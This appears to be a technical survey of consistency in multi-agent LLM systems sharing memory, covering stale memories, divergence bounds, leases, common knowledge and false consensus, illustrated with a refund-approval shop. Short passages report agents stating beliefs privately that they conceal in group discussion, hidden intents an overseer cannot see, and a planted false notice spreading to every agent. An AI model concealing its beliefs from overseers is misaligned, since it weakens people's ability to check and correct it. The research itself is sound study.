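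Incomplete links also make sound memories look unfounded. When a memory's attached citations did not support it, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) searched the wider conversation history, and found support for about 60% of such memories. About a fifth of all the memories in the study remained unsupported.

Some inputs are definitions rather than records. Suppose the shop keeps a list of "regular customers", defined as those with three orders, and then raises the requirement to five. The list is now wrong although no order has changed. *MemShift* (2026) therefore stores the version of the definition along with the state of the sources. None of the three portable memory formats it examined does so.

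### False and unused links

A false link can be worse than a missing one. If the summarising agent writes "refunds up to 100 are allowed" from version 1 but the software links the summary to version 2, PlanFence finds that *F* = *H* and allows the refund of 80. A programming mistake could cause this as easily as deliberate forgery. PROV lets provenance records have their own provenance, which can show who declared the link but not whether it is true.

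Developers can avoid most omissions by linking each output to every record the model received. In PlanFence, extra links can cause unnecessary replanning or blocking, but they don't hide a stale input. Asking the model which records it used would give a shorter list, but models often leave out what influenced them.

An accurate link to a genuine input doesn't show that a change to the input matters. Tether treated 9.6% of still-valid results as unsettled because something they depended on had a newer version, and the agent had to verify them again each time it relied on them. The link also doesn't show that the agent used the input correctly. When Chen and colleagues replayed their 30 recorded decisions without changing any requirement, every version matched, but two of the decisions were wrong.

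## Testing whether agents understand the same record the same way

Matching versions show that two agents have the same text, but they may still apply it differently. Suppose the policy record is "Refund limit 50. A manager must approve anything higher", and a customer returns two items that cost 40 each. One approving agent applies the limit to the whole order and asks a manager. Another applies it to each item and refunds the full 80 without asking. Both have read the current version, neither has an old copy in its context, and every derivation link points to the right record.

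*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a similar case between two people. A technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old codebase written for the Lua version of Torch, but the engineer spends the week learning the newer PyTorch. Ambiguous terms like this accounted for only 24% of the disagreements in the paper's dataset. The rest concerned criteria, scope, procedure or unstated assumptions.

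### Acknowledging an update without using it

An agent can also give the right answer when asked about a change and then ignore the change in its work. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios to test this. In each one, a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The two remarks are buried in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. Three questions per scenario, 1,200 in all, test different things:

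- Recognition: does the user still cycle to work?
- Resistance to a false premise: since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Adaptation: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The last question mentions neither the bike nor the leg, so it is the closest to ordinary work.

| System | Recognition | Resistance | Adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
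| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o mini | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

*Correct answers in per cent*

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised the change when asked directly, but mostly accepted the old fact when a question assumed it. This matters for teams because a colleague's message often contains such an assumption, as in "since the limit is 100, please approve the 80".

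As soon as new information arrives, the researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, decides which old memories are still valid and gives the model only those as current facts. This made the system much better at resisting false premises, but it still adapted its advice in little more than a third of cases.

Retrieving the new information was often not enough. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the update for 67.8% of the adaptation questions, but 78.6% of the answers to those questions were still wrong. Some software makes this worse. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Graphiti, a deployed memory system, marks outdated facts as invalid when new ones arrive, but by default ignores those marks when reading the store.

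The *STALE* scores call for some caution because half of the scenarios involve a change that affects the old fact only indirectly, which can make the right answer debatable. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user has left Portland, but a cautious one might suspect the user is only on holiday.

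Newer results are also much higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on indirect scenarios in the original test, while *TRACE* (2026), a method for managing the validity of agents' memories, scored 91% and 90% with a Gemini model on two groups of these scenarios. Much of the improvement probably comes from a different model or set-up, because *TRACE*'s simple "static" baseline scored 78% and 70% on the same groups.

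### Checking the answer as well as the memory

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, let the agent draft its answer and then check the draft for outdated assumptions. The obvious method is to list what the draft assumes about the user and compare each assumption with memory. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this found 88% of the outdated assumptions in answers to recognition questions and all of them where the question contained the false premise. In open-ended advice, it found only 38%. A list of weekend ideas in Seattle depends on the user living there, but may not include that assumption in the text. Giving the checker examples or asking it to reason step by step lowered the 38% to 13%.

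The StateAuditor system therefore also works in the opposite direction, taking each fact that has changed in memory and testing whether the draft fits the new value. On the full *STALE* benchmark, unchecked drafts scored 39.5%, and checking in both directions raised this to 68.6%. A newer version, which also looks for dated quotations showing the old and new values, reached 73.6%. This five-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.2 points. It is unlikely to come from extra computation, since a control with the same evidence and number of calls scored only 69.2%. Three full runs of the newer version averaged 73.3%, varying by about 0.2 points. However, the newer version brought no improvement on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

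The quotations show where a change came from and when, but not what it means. Sun and He tested the quotation check on 900 proposed changes with faulty dates, quotations or reasoning paths, and it rejected them all. But it accepted all 290 proposals with genuine quotations and dates in which the newer fact did not replace the older one.

False alarms are the main drawback. The full version rewrote 80% of answers in cases where nothing had changed, mostly by adding a question asking the user to confirm something. Limiting it to clear repairs reduced this to 3% and lowered the score only to 72.3%. If an agent that approves refunds asked "is the limit still 50?" before most of them, the manager would soon start answering without checking.

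### Ways to compare two agents

These studies compare one agent with a known right answer. A team may have no such answer and want to know only whether its agents agree. Software can then compare the agents in several ways:

| Method | What it can miss | What it can wrongly report |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each agent to decide the same cases | Differences in cases nobody asked about | Random variation, or a badly worded question |
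| Extract each agent's claims into fixed fields | Unstated assumptions, and anything without a field | Mistakes in extraction |
| Have a model look for contradictions | The same words used with different meanings | Statements that apply to different situations |
| Measure the distance between embeddings | A changed number or a missing "not" | Different wording with the same effect |
| Compare the actions each agent considers permitted | Actions that nobody listed | Differences that no real case would expose |

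Fixed fields work well for differences someone has foreseen. Both approving agents would enter "limit: 50" and "above the limit: ask a manager", so their forms would match unless the form also had a field for whether the limit applies to an order or an item. A higher divergence score can also reflect better measurement. Yi and Song, who compared agents' reports field by field, point out that revealing evidence the harness had hidden may increase measured divergence, because the difference then appears in the reports.

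Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent texts, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Negation changes them little, so "pay refunds above 50" and "do not pay refunds above 50" can get similar lists. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) therefore used a contradiction model that could override the embedding score. They then asked three medically trained annotators to rate how well 50 pairs of agents' explanations matched. The combined score had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.31 for the embeddings alone. The pairs all had fairly high scores, which lowers such correlations, but a shop could not safely pick a cut-off from these results.

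Similar reasoning also doesn't guarantee the same decision. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents with different priorities decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 items from a hate-speech dataset. In 76 cases the agents gave similar reasons but split on the decision, and in 118 they agreed on the decision for different reasons. Software that compared only the explanations would have missed the 76 split decisions and flagged the 118 agreements. Wawer and Chudziak measured the similarity of the reasons with embeddings, which they call a coarse proxy, and the counts depend on the threshold they set.

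### A definition based on permitted actions

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a model called Epistemic State Replication. Each agent has a log of evidence and its own summaries, plans and inferences, which link back to that evidence. The logs must be identical across agents, but the summaries, plans and inferences only have to be compatible.

Let *S* be an agent's state, such as the text in its context, and let *E*(*S*) be what that state means for its work. If *d* measures the distance between two meanings, agents *A* and *B* are compatible within a tolerance ε when

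*d*(*E*(*S*_A), *E*(*S*_B)) ≤ ε.

To make this usable, He and Yu tie it to actions. Whoever deploys the system chooses one of three conditions:

1. For the current request, both agents choose permitted actions that count as equivalent.
2. The agents agree on which actions from a safety-critical list are permitted.
3. The actions that only one of the agents considers permitted have a total weight of at most β.

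The choice of condition matters in the shop example. For a refund of 30, both agents pay, so the first condition holds. It fails when the order with two items arrives, because one agent pays and the other asks a manager. If "pay more than 50 on one order without a manager" is on the critical list, checking the second condition reveals the difference before any such order arrives. Under the third condition, the agents count as compatible if such orders have a weight of 5% and β is 10%, even though those customers get different answers depending on which agent handles their case.

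Tolerances also add up across comparisons. If *A* is within ε of *B*, and *B* is within ε of *C*, then *A* and *C* can be as much as 2ε apart. In a chain of ten agents where only neighbours are compared, the first and last can differ by as much as 9ε. Requiring every agent to be within ε of a single reference limits the gap between any two to 2ε.

The difficult part is *E*, for which He and Yu suggest a rule-based policy checker, a schema, a classifier, embeddings with a threshold or a human reviewer. The definition is therefore subject to the errors of whichever one a team chooses. It relies on a trusted verifier to decide what counts as compatible, although He and Yu list verifier mistakes among the faults a system may face. Under further assumptions, they also derive a bound on divergence over time.

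Their only test was a simulation in which five agents managed 100 imaginary cloud services. They report a single recorded run, so variation between runs can't be estimated. The run measured speed and repeated faults but did not establish how often the verifier judged compatibility correctly.

### How many questions to ask

Developers can compare how agents understand a record by giving them the same cases to decide, which requires no general theory of meaning. To test the two agents that approve refunds, the shop's software can copy each agent's context, add a refund request to the copy, record the decision and discard the copy. The working agents never see the request, and using a new copy each time prevents one answer from influencing the next. The software should ask "A customer returns two items at 40 each. Do you pay, refuse or ask a manager?" rather than "What is the limit?", because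 the *STALE* results show that an agent can answer a question like the second correctly and still decide wrongly.

Suppose the agents differ on 5% of the relevant cases and always answer the same case in the same way. A randomly chosen case then misses the difference with probability 0.95, and 20 independent ones find at least one difference with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Reaching 95% takes 59 cases. If 20 cases reveal no difference, the agents could still differ on up to about 14% of cases, at 95% confidence. The cases also have to be independent draws from the shop's real work, because 20 versions of a request for 30 provide little more information than one. A tester can find this difference sooner by choosing orders with several items, or amounts just above 50. But the tester then has to guess where the difference lies, and the share of conflicting answers no longer estimates how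 often the agents would conflict in practice.

Language models don't always answer the same case in the same way, so the software also needs to ask each agent the same question repeatedly. Suppose both agents understand the policy identically, but each gives the wrong answer by chance 2% of the time. With two possible answers, they will disagree on 3.9% of cases. A 20-case test will then find at least one disagreement 55% of the time, so a single conflicting answer is weak evidence that the agents' beliefs differ.

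For one case with the options "pay" and "ask a manager", let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that agents *A* and *B* pay. The two agents disagree with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two answers from *A* disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*), and two from *B* with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*). Subtracting the average of the last two probabilities from the first leaves (*a* − *b*)², which is zero only if both agents are equally likely to pay.

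| *A* pays | *B* pays | *A* and *B* disagree | Average disagreement with itself | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 18% | 64% |

In the first row, the agents conflict with each other half the time, but each conflicts with itself just as often, so the shop should probably clarify the record. In the second row, most of the conflict comes from a stable difference between the agents.

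The format of the questions can also add noise. Liu, Luo and colleagues shuffled the order of their questions and answer options, then checked again whether participants' answers differed. The result was the same for just over 92% of the questions.

### Agreement that hides a difference

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to find disagreements that a conversation had left unspoken. A model writes the questions from the transcript and the participants' public roles, and each participant answers separately. For the main test, they planted disagreements in artificial dialogues, forbade the speakers to debate them, and had another model play the participants.

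The scores are F1, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of disagreements found. GPT-5.4 scored 32.2% when it listed the hidden disagreements it suspected. Having it write questions for the participants raised the score to 49.5%. When it could also see the participants' private goals, assumptions and thoughts, it scored 84.4%, so most of the difficulty came from missing information.

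A smaller model trained for the task then wrote questions after 18 real meetings with 43 people. It found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed nobody had voiced. The method also helped teams of AI agents on HiddenBench, a set of collaborative tasks. Teams succeeded in 24.6% of cases after ordinary discussion and 35.4% when they also received the trained model's questions. When agents were instead asked to reconsider whether they still disagreed, they had more extra discussion than the questions produced but succeeded in only 26.2% of cases.

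Discussion can make agents seem to agree more than they do. Wang and Yang had three agents answer medical questions, read each other's answers and revise their own. They then compared the reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer. On one of two question sets, the rate of contradictions between matched steps fell from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the average similarity of the reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. On the other set, the overall alignment score barely changed.

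The fall in contradictions is the less certain of the two findings. After the discussion, about 14% of the questions had no majority answer, so the comparison left them out. If all of them counted as complete contradictions, the contradiction rate would be higher than among agents that had never talked. The finding that discussion did not bring the agents' reasoning closer together holds even under this worst-case assumption.

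Wang and Yang also tried requiring each agent to state a claim, name a medical fact that supports it and take a position on another agent's claim. Similarity rose to 0.914, while contradictions stayed at 12.7%, well above the rate after free discussion. They attribute the higher rate to clearer writing, which exposes conflicts that vague text would hide.

When agents make the same decision for different reasons, the difference matters if it leads them to different decisions later. Suppose two agents refuse a refund of 80, one because it exceeds the limit and the other because the customer applied too late. If a customer requested 80 on time, the first agent would refuse and the second would not. Wawer and Chudziak, by contrast, treat agreement for different reasons as a good sign, and human annotators disagreed least about the 118 items where it occurred. Both views can be right, since independent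 reasons may support the present decision and still lead to different ones later.

Agents may also keep a changed belief out of the conversation. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran group discussions in which three of ten agents kept asserting a false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other agents the question in a separate, private call. These agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. When they gave the false answer only in private, they usually hedged or ignored the claim in the discussion. The pattern also held for agents that spoke last in a round, which makes it less likely that agents changed their minds between speaking and answering privately.

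### What the shared store can tell an overseer

An overseer who reads only the shared store can see which texts the agents received, which stored statements contradict each other and which decisions the agents recorded, but cannot tell how an agent would apply a record to a new kind of case. Even a written explanation is not conclusive. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* points out that the same statement can come from different hidden intents.

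Recorded decisions are better evidence than recorded agreement. If one agent paid 80 for two items and another sent a matching order to a manager, the overseer knows that they treated similar cases differently, though a single difference like this could be due to chance.

Hidden differences are especially hard to find from only one side's view. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) analysed conversations in which one person guides another using maps that don't quite match. If the guide's map shows a landmark twice and the follower's shows it once, both can be confident while meaning different places. Their software found 65% of the misunderstandings when it modelled what each person thought the other meant, and 26% when it didn't. It also had both maps and could use later parts of the conversation. An overseer of the shared memory has no equivalent of the second map.

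If the overseer has saved copies of the agents' contexts, the overseer could give both agents the order with two items several times and compare their answers. If the overseer has only the store, the overseer can still look for wording that allows two readings and change "refund limit 50" to "refund limit 50 per order".

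## Limiting how long and how far agents can diverge

An approving agent doesn't always need the latest version of every record. If the shop has used little of its daily refund budget, a total that is a minute old is good enough for most decisions. Designers can therefore let copies fall behind, up to a limit they set.

### Age, missed versions, size and order

Yu and Vahdat, in *Design and Evaluation of a Continuous Consistency Model for Replicated Services*, present TACT, software that enforces such limits across several copies of an application's data. It has three measures: staleness, numerical error and order error. Numerical error adds up the changes that a copy lacks, each with a weight that the application chooses. If every change has a weight of one, it simply counts missed versions, so in practice there are four kinds of bound:

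| Bound | What it limits | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Age | How long ago the oldest missing change happened | No approving agent lacks a change that is more than a minute old |
| Missed versions | How many changes are missing | No agent is more than one version of the limit behind |
| Numerical error | The total size of the missing changes | An agent's total for today's refunds is off by at most 200 |
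| Order | How many changes may still move or be undone | An agent's complaints list has at most three unsettled edits |

By the first measure, a copy that an agent read an hour ago is still fresh if nobody has changed the record since.

In one of Yu and Vahdat's examples, two copies, A and B, each hold a pair of running totals. Copy A lacks one change, which adds 1. Copy B lacks three changes, which add 1, 1 and 3, so its numerical error is 5. A has the larger order error because three of the changes it contains could still be reordered, compared with two for B.

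When an operation would break a bound, TACT makes it wait until the copies have exchanged enough changes. In tests with three applications, this allowed up to ten times the throughput of strict consistency. The right bound can vary during the day. One test application sold airline seats, where a double booking is easy to fix on an empty flight but harder as the flight fills up. Similarly, an error of 200 in a refund budget matters little in the morning but could matter a lot when only 150 is left.

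Numerical bounds work better for budgets and stock levels than for policies written in sentences. To apply one to a refund policy, someone would have to decide how much weight to give a change such as the removal of "a manager must approve", and the answer depends on which refunds customers request next. Bounds on age and missed versions don't require that judgement, but they don't limit the damage, because the single version an agent misses may have halved the refund limit.

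### Leases and expiry times

The simplest way to limit the age of an agent's copy of a record is to have it expire after, say, 60 seconds, so the agent must read the record again. Parakhin notes that this wastes reads on records that rarely change. A read lease gives an agent a fixed period during which the store will not change the record. An agent that approves refunds can rely on the refund limit for the length of a 60-second lease, but management may have to wait a minute to lower it.

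In Parakhin's system, an agent that wants to change a document takes out a lease, which gives it the exclusive right to do so for 30 seconds by default. If the agent crashes, the lease expires and other agents can continue. In tests on slow cloud machines, where the model's replies sometimes took more than 20 seconds, leases ran out while models were still generating, and the system threw away valid work. Longer leases would prevent this but would keep a document locked for longer after a crash. Parakhin offers only rules of thumb for choosing the length.

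The same system has a staleness limit, *K*. Parakhin describes it in one place as a number of missed writes and in another as a number of the agent's own steps. These can differ widely, since other agents may make ten changes during one long step. The formula in the published specification matches neither description, because it subtracts a version number from a step count. With *K* = 3, an agent would break the limit by reading an unchanged document five times. Parakhin reports that a model checker found no violations, so the version it checked presumably had a further restriction. With *K* = 0, an agent must check with the central service at every access, which removes the savings from caching.

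### Predicting staleness without preventing it

Many databases enforce no bound at all, yet usually return current data. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, calculated how often. Suppose a database keeps *N* copies of a record, confirms a write once *W* copies have it, and answers a read from *R* copies. If it chooses the copies at random, a read misses the latest write with probability

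*p* = C(*N* − *W*, *R*) / C(*N*, *R*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With three copies and *W* = *R* = 1, *p* is two thirds. The chance of missing all of the last *k* writes is *p*ᵏ, so a read returns one of the last two versions 56% of the time and one of the last ten 98% of the time.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that a write never spreads beyond the first *W* copies. In real databases, the write keeps spreading, usually within milliseconds. Bailis and colleagues used delays measured in one company's production system to estimate that 99.9% of reads would be current 202 milliseconds after a write. Accepting that window reduced the combined time for a slow read and a slow write from 230 to 43 milliseconds. These are predictions, so a particular read could still be much further behind.

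For an agent that generates for 30 seconds, a window of 202 milliseconds hardly matters compared with the time its copy of the data spends in context. The long generation does leave time to catch a stale read. A database that answers from the fastest replica still receives the slower replicas' replies a moment later, and Bailis and colleagues suggest comparing them with the answer it gave. If a reply contained a newer value, a warning would usually arrive while the model was still generating, in time for the software to stop it. Some warnings would be false, because the newer value might not have been confirmed when the read began.

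### The chance of a change during generation

Suppose a record changes at random, on average once every 600 seconds, and an agent generates for 30 seconds before it commits its output. The chance of at least one change in that time is

1 − e^(−30/600) = 1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 4.9%.

If the agent relies on five such records, the chance that at least one of them changes is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. The calculation assumes that:

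- changes arrive at a constant average rate, and one change makes the next neither more nor less likely
- the records change independently of each other and of the agent's work
- the agent's copies are current when generation begins

These assumptions often fail for real records. If management always revises all five records together, the risk for the five drops to 4.9%, the same as for one. No matter how the changes are linked, it can't exceed five times 4.9%, or about 24%. The risk for a single record is higher if the same event triggers both the agent's task and the change, such as a wave of complaints that leads to both refund requests and a new refund limit.

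An expiry time adds to the 30 seconds. If the agent may start with a copy that is already 60 seconds old, the window is 90 seconds and the chance rises to 14%. Limiting how many versions an agent can miss helps even less here. The chance of two or more changes in 30 seconds is only 0.12%, so a rule of "at most one version behind" would almost always hold and would permit nearly all the errors.

Chen and colleagues ran replays in which the relevant requirement changed at random while PlanFence's one permitted replacement plan was being prepared. The action should go ahead only if no change arrives during that delay. The probability of this is e^(−rate × delay), which can be compared with the replay results.

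| Delay | Changes per second | Expected completions out of 30 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 | 23.4 | 22 |
| 1 s | 1 | 11.0 | 9 |
| 1 s | 2 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2 s | 0.25 | 18.2 | 16 |
| 2 s | 1 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2 s | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

The observed numbers are slightly lower than the formula predicts, partly because the check takes time and two trials failed to start. The researchers generated the changes randomly at a constant rate, so the close match supports the arithmetic but not the assumption that real records change this way.

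### Announcing every update or checking before every action

An agent can learn of changes in two ways. The owner of a record can announce each new version to every agent, or the agent can ask the owner for the current version just before taking an external action. In both methods, which Chen and colleagues compared, the software then checks whether the agent's plan is based on the current versions.

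Their cost model counts bytes. Let ρ be the number of changes per external action, *N* the number of agents and *c*ₕ the size of one announcement to one agent. Let *d* be the number of inputs the action depends on, *q* the size of a query about one input, including the reply, and ν the number of times the software checks. Announcing costs about ρ(*N* − 1)*c*ₕ per action and checking costs about ν*dq*. Checking is cheaper when ρ exceeds

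ρ* = ν*dq* / ((*N* − 1)*c*ₕ).

For example, suppose there are five agents, the action depends on one input, and a query is twice the size of an announcement. With a single check, ρ* is 2/4, so checking sends less data than announcing when there is more than one change for every two actions. If the first check leads to a new plan and the software has to check again, the threshold rises to one change per action.

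The model doesn't predict waiting time, so Chen and colleagues measured that separately. They replayed recorded decisions by five agents with the delays of a real mobile network:

| Changes per action | Wait with announcements | Wait with PlanFence | Data with announcements | Data with PlanFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
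| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

*Medians per external action*

PlanFence's wait stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds across a 64-fold range of update rates, while the wait with announcements grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds. At one change per action, PlanFence sent less data but took longer, because the agent must wait for the owner's reply before acting. At four changes per action, PlanFence's wait also rose with the number of inputs to the action, from 224 milliseconds with one input to 422 with eight.

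A refund limit that changes twice a year belongs at the top of the table, and a stock level that changes with every sale belongs further down. But agents that depend on announcements can't tell a lost message from no change, whereas they can detect an unanswered query. A shop that prefers announcements could send them at regular intervals even when nothing has changed, and have agents stop if one fails to arrive.

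Chen and colleagues also tried making announcements less often, which amounts to an age bound. At four changes per action, announcing after every second unit of work cut the wait from 403 to 333 milliseconds, but 42 of 330 actions used outdated inputs. Announcing after every sixteenth unit cut the wait to 61 milliseconds, but 291 actions used outdated inputs. The test was severe because an input changed before every action. Still, it shows that a system can stay within its age bound while most of its actions use outdated inputs.

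### Between the last check and the effect

A change can still arrive after the last check, as it did for one of the 252 actions that PlanFence released in the replays with continuing changes. The gap in that case was nine milliseconds. If a record changes every 600 seconds on average, a change would fall within a gap that long about once in 67,000 actions. The risk grows if the payment waits in a queue after the check.

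To close the gap, the service that carries out the action has to check the version itself. A bank can't do this for the shop because it doesn't have the refund limit. The shop could instead send all payments and all changes to the limit through one service of its own, which would handle them one at a time. A payment would then be valid if the limit allowed it when that service accepted it, even if the money moved later. A read lease on the limit could also close the gap if either the payment takes effect before the lease ends or the bank rejects requests that arrive late.

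### Why agents cannot be certain that they agree

Suppose management wants two approving agents to switch to the new limit at the same moment, but neither may switch unless it is certain that the other will, and messages between them can get lost. No protocol can solve this problem, which *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses for two generals who must attack together and whose messenger may be captured.

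To see why, suppose some exchange of messages is enough, and take the shortest one. The sender of the last message switches without knowing whether it arrived. Since the agents always switch together, the recipient must switch even if the message is lost. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts its being the shortest. If no messages were needed, the agents would switch without communicating.

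Halpern and Moses explain the result through levels of knowledge. The first level is that everyone knows the limit is 50, the second is that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if every level holds, and agents can be certain of acting together only if their joint action is common knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of messages is enough to create common knowledge.

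Guaranteed delivery doesn't give agents common knowledge if messages can take arbitrarily long. Even a small uncertainty about delivery time can prevent it. If a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and doesn't state when it was sent, each further level of knowing that the other agent knows takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge. With a shared clock, the sender can include the time in the message, and the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge one second later.

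Sharing a store doesn't ensure that agents know what their colleagues know, because an approving agent decides from its context window, which holds copies from earlier reads. Halpern and Moses observe that all levels of group knowledge coincide when processors' knowledge is based on the contents of a common memory, but the agent's knowledge is based on its own copies. An agent that finds "refund limit 50" in the store can't tell from this whether its colleague has read the record too.

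*Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised notion of common knowledge that can support similar reasoning in changing settings where the traditional kind does not arise. The simultaneous switch is still impossible, because the argument about the last message doesn't depend on the definition of common knowledge.

Most teams can manage without common knowledge. If each approving agent acknowledges the new limit, the policy agent knows they have all received it and can tell management so, even though the approving agents don't know whether their acknowledgements arrived. Halpern and Moses also define a weaker state in which everyone learns a fact within a fixed interval, which agents can reach if messages always arrive within known limits. The shop could announce in the morning that the limit of 50 applies to claims made after noon. This coordinates what the agents have received,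 though a model may still fail to apply a notice in its context.

### What to give up when the network fails

A network partition splits a system into groups that can't reach each other. While it lasts, an agent can't tell whether a record is unchanged or has a new version on the other side. The agent must either stop, which makes the service unavailable, or continue and risk exceeding the divergence bound.

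The kind of bound determines which agent has to stop. With an age bound of one minute, an approving agent that loses contact must stop approving after a minute. In TACT, the writer enforces a numerical bound by sending its changes to the other copies, so if the shop allowed no missed versions of the limit, the policy agent could not lower it while any approving agent was unreachable. The shop probably wouldn't want this, because management would want the new limit to apply at once wherever it can.

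A looser numerical bound lets both sides continue for a while. Suppose two agents approve refunds from a shared daily budget of 1,000, and each may pay out up to 100 that the other hasn't heard about. Each agent treats the other's 100 as already spent, so together they can't exceed the budget. If the connection fails, each can keep paying small refunds until its allowance or the budget runs out.

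PlanFence blocks an action if an owner doesn't reply. Parakhin's protocol assumes that its central service never crashes or gets cut off, so whoever deploys it must decide whether to block actions if it does. A shop could stop payments during a network partition but let agents continue drafting replies to customers, which someone can correct before sending.

### Bounded eventual coherence

The limits so far concern copies of records. In Epistemic State Replication, He and Yu also try to bound the distance between beliefs, that is, between what two agents' states mean for their decisions. Agents exchange short summaries of their conclusions and merge them into their own. Let *d*ₜ be the distance after *t* rounds. He and Yu assume that merging multiplies the distance by a factor γ below 1, and that errors by models and checkers add at most δ per round on average. The expected distance then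 satisfies

E[*d*ₜ] ≤ γᵗ*d*₀ + δ(1 − γᵗ)/(1 − γ).

As *t* grows, the right-hand side approaches δ/(1 − γ). He and Yu call this result bounded eventual coherence.

Suppose each round halves the distance and then adds 0.1. A distance of 1 becomes 0.6, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and settles at 0.2. If merging removes only a tenth of the distance each round, it settles at 1. If merging removes nothing, the bound rises by 0.1 every round and no longer limits the distance.

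The bound applies to the average, so individual gaps can be much larger. If the average is 0.2, He and Yu's method guarantees only that the distance exceeds 0.4 at most half the time. For 95% confidence, the guaranteed radius is 4, which is uninformative if the distance cannot exceed 1.

Most of the result depends on the assumption that merging brings beliefs closer. This is a strong assumption, according to He and Yu, who warn that it does not hold for language-model reasoning in general. They expect it to hold only under strict conditions, including a limited vocabulary of concepts, an audited checker and explicit rules for resolving contradictions.

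A rule that seems clear can still make agents diverge if they interpret it differently. Suppose two agents that approve refunds both refuse every refund above 50, so their distance is zero. Both then receive the message "a manager can approve more than 50 per purchase". One takes "purchase" to mean an order and the other an item, so they now treat some requests differently. Multiplying zero by γ gives zero, so merging alone should have left them in agreement. The new difference can count as error in the theorem, but δ must then be large enough to cover such misunderstandings, which weakens the bound.

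No one seems to have published evidence that the assumption holds in a deployed system. He and Yu's simulation did not measure γ or δ. A team could estimate them by giving two agents the same test cases before and after a merge and comparing how often they disagree. A single bad merge could show that a proposed pair of values is wrong, but even many successful merges would not prove that every future message will bring the agents closer. Replacing the model would require new tests.

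Developers can prove the assumption for structured records. If the software replaces "limit 100, version 1" with "limit 50, version 2" in both agents' contexts, a developer can confirm by reading the code that their copies of the limit become identical. If ordinary code also compares each refund with the limit, the agents' decisions under that rule will match too. If a model has to interpret the policy, the team can only test how often its agents agree.

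## When all agents agree on something false

If two agents disagree about the refund limit, at least one of them is wrong, and comparing their beliefs can reveal the error, but not if they share the same false belief. Methods that keep agents' beliefs consistent can therefore hide one agent's mistake by spreading it to the whole team.

Suppose a customer writes, "Someone told me regular customers can get up to 100 back." The summarising agent mistakes this for policy and stores "regular customers: refunds up to 100". A second agent copies the rule into a reply template. A third, which writes the shop's help page, finds both texts and adds the rule with the note "confirmed by two records". The approving agent then considers a refund of 80 and finds three records that agree. All three are the latest versions, their links are accurate, and the agent's vector clock covers them. But the only evidence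 for the rule is a customer's remark. Without shared memory, only the summarising agent would have been wrong.

### How one error reaches every agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define false consensus as occurring when the share of agents that rely on a false claim rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for several rounds. To measure how an error spreads, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a data-source migration into one agent's instructions, then ran teams built with six common frameworks.

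In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. In chains, the error spread one agent at a time. In teams organised around a central agent, it reached everyone once that agent had adopted it. The spread in these centralised teams depended heavily on where the error started. With LangGraph, an error that started at the centre reached all the agents, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of them.

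Agents normally trust their instructions, so this test gave the error more authority than an ordinary mistake would have. Errors can also shrink as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which three different models refined each other's answers. In three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual consistency and quality dropped slightly at each step.

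### What happens after a false record enters the store

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on MemTX, tested shared memory directly in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents shared a store for six rounds, then a separate agent, the consumer, answered a question using only the store. The researchers ran 100 set-ups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

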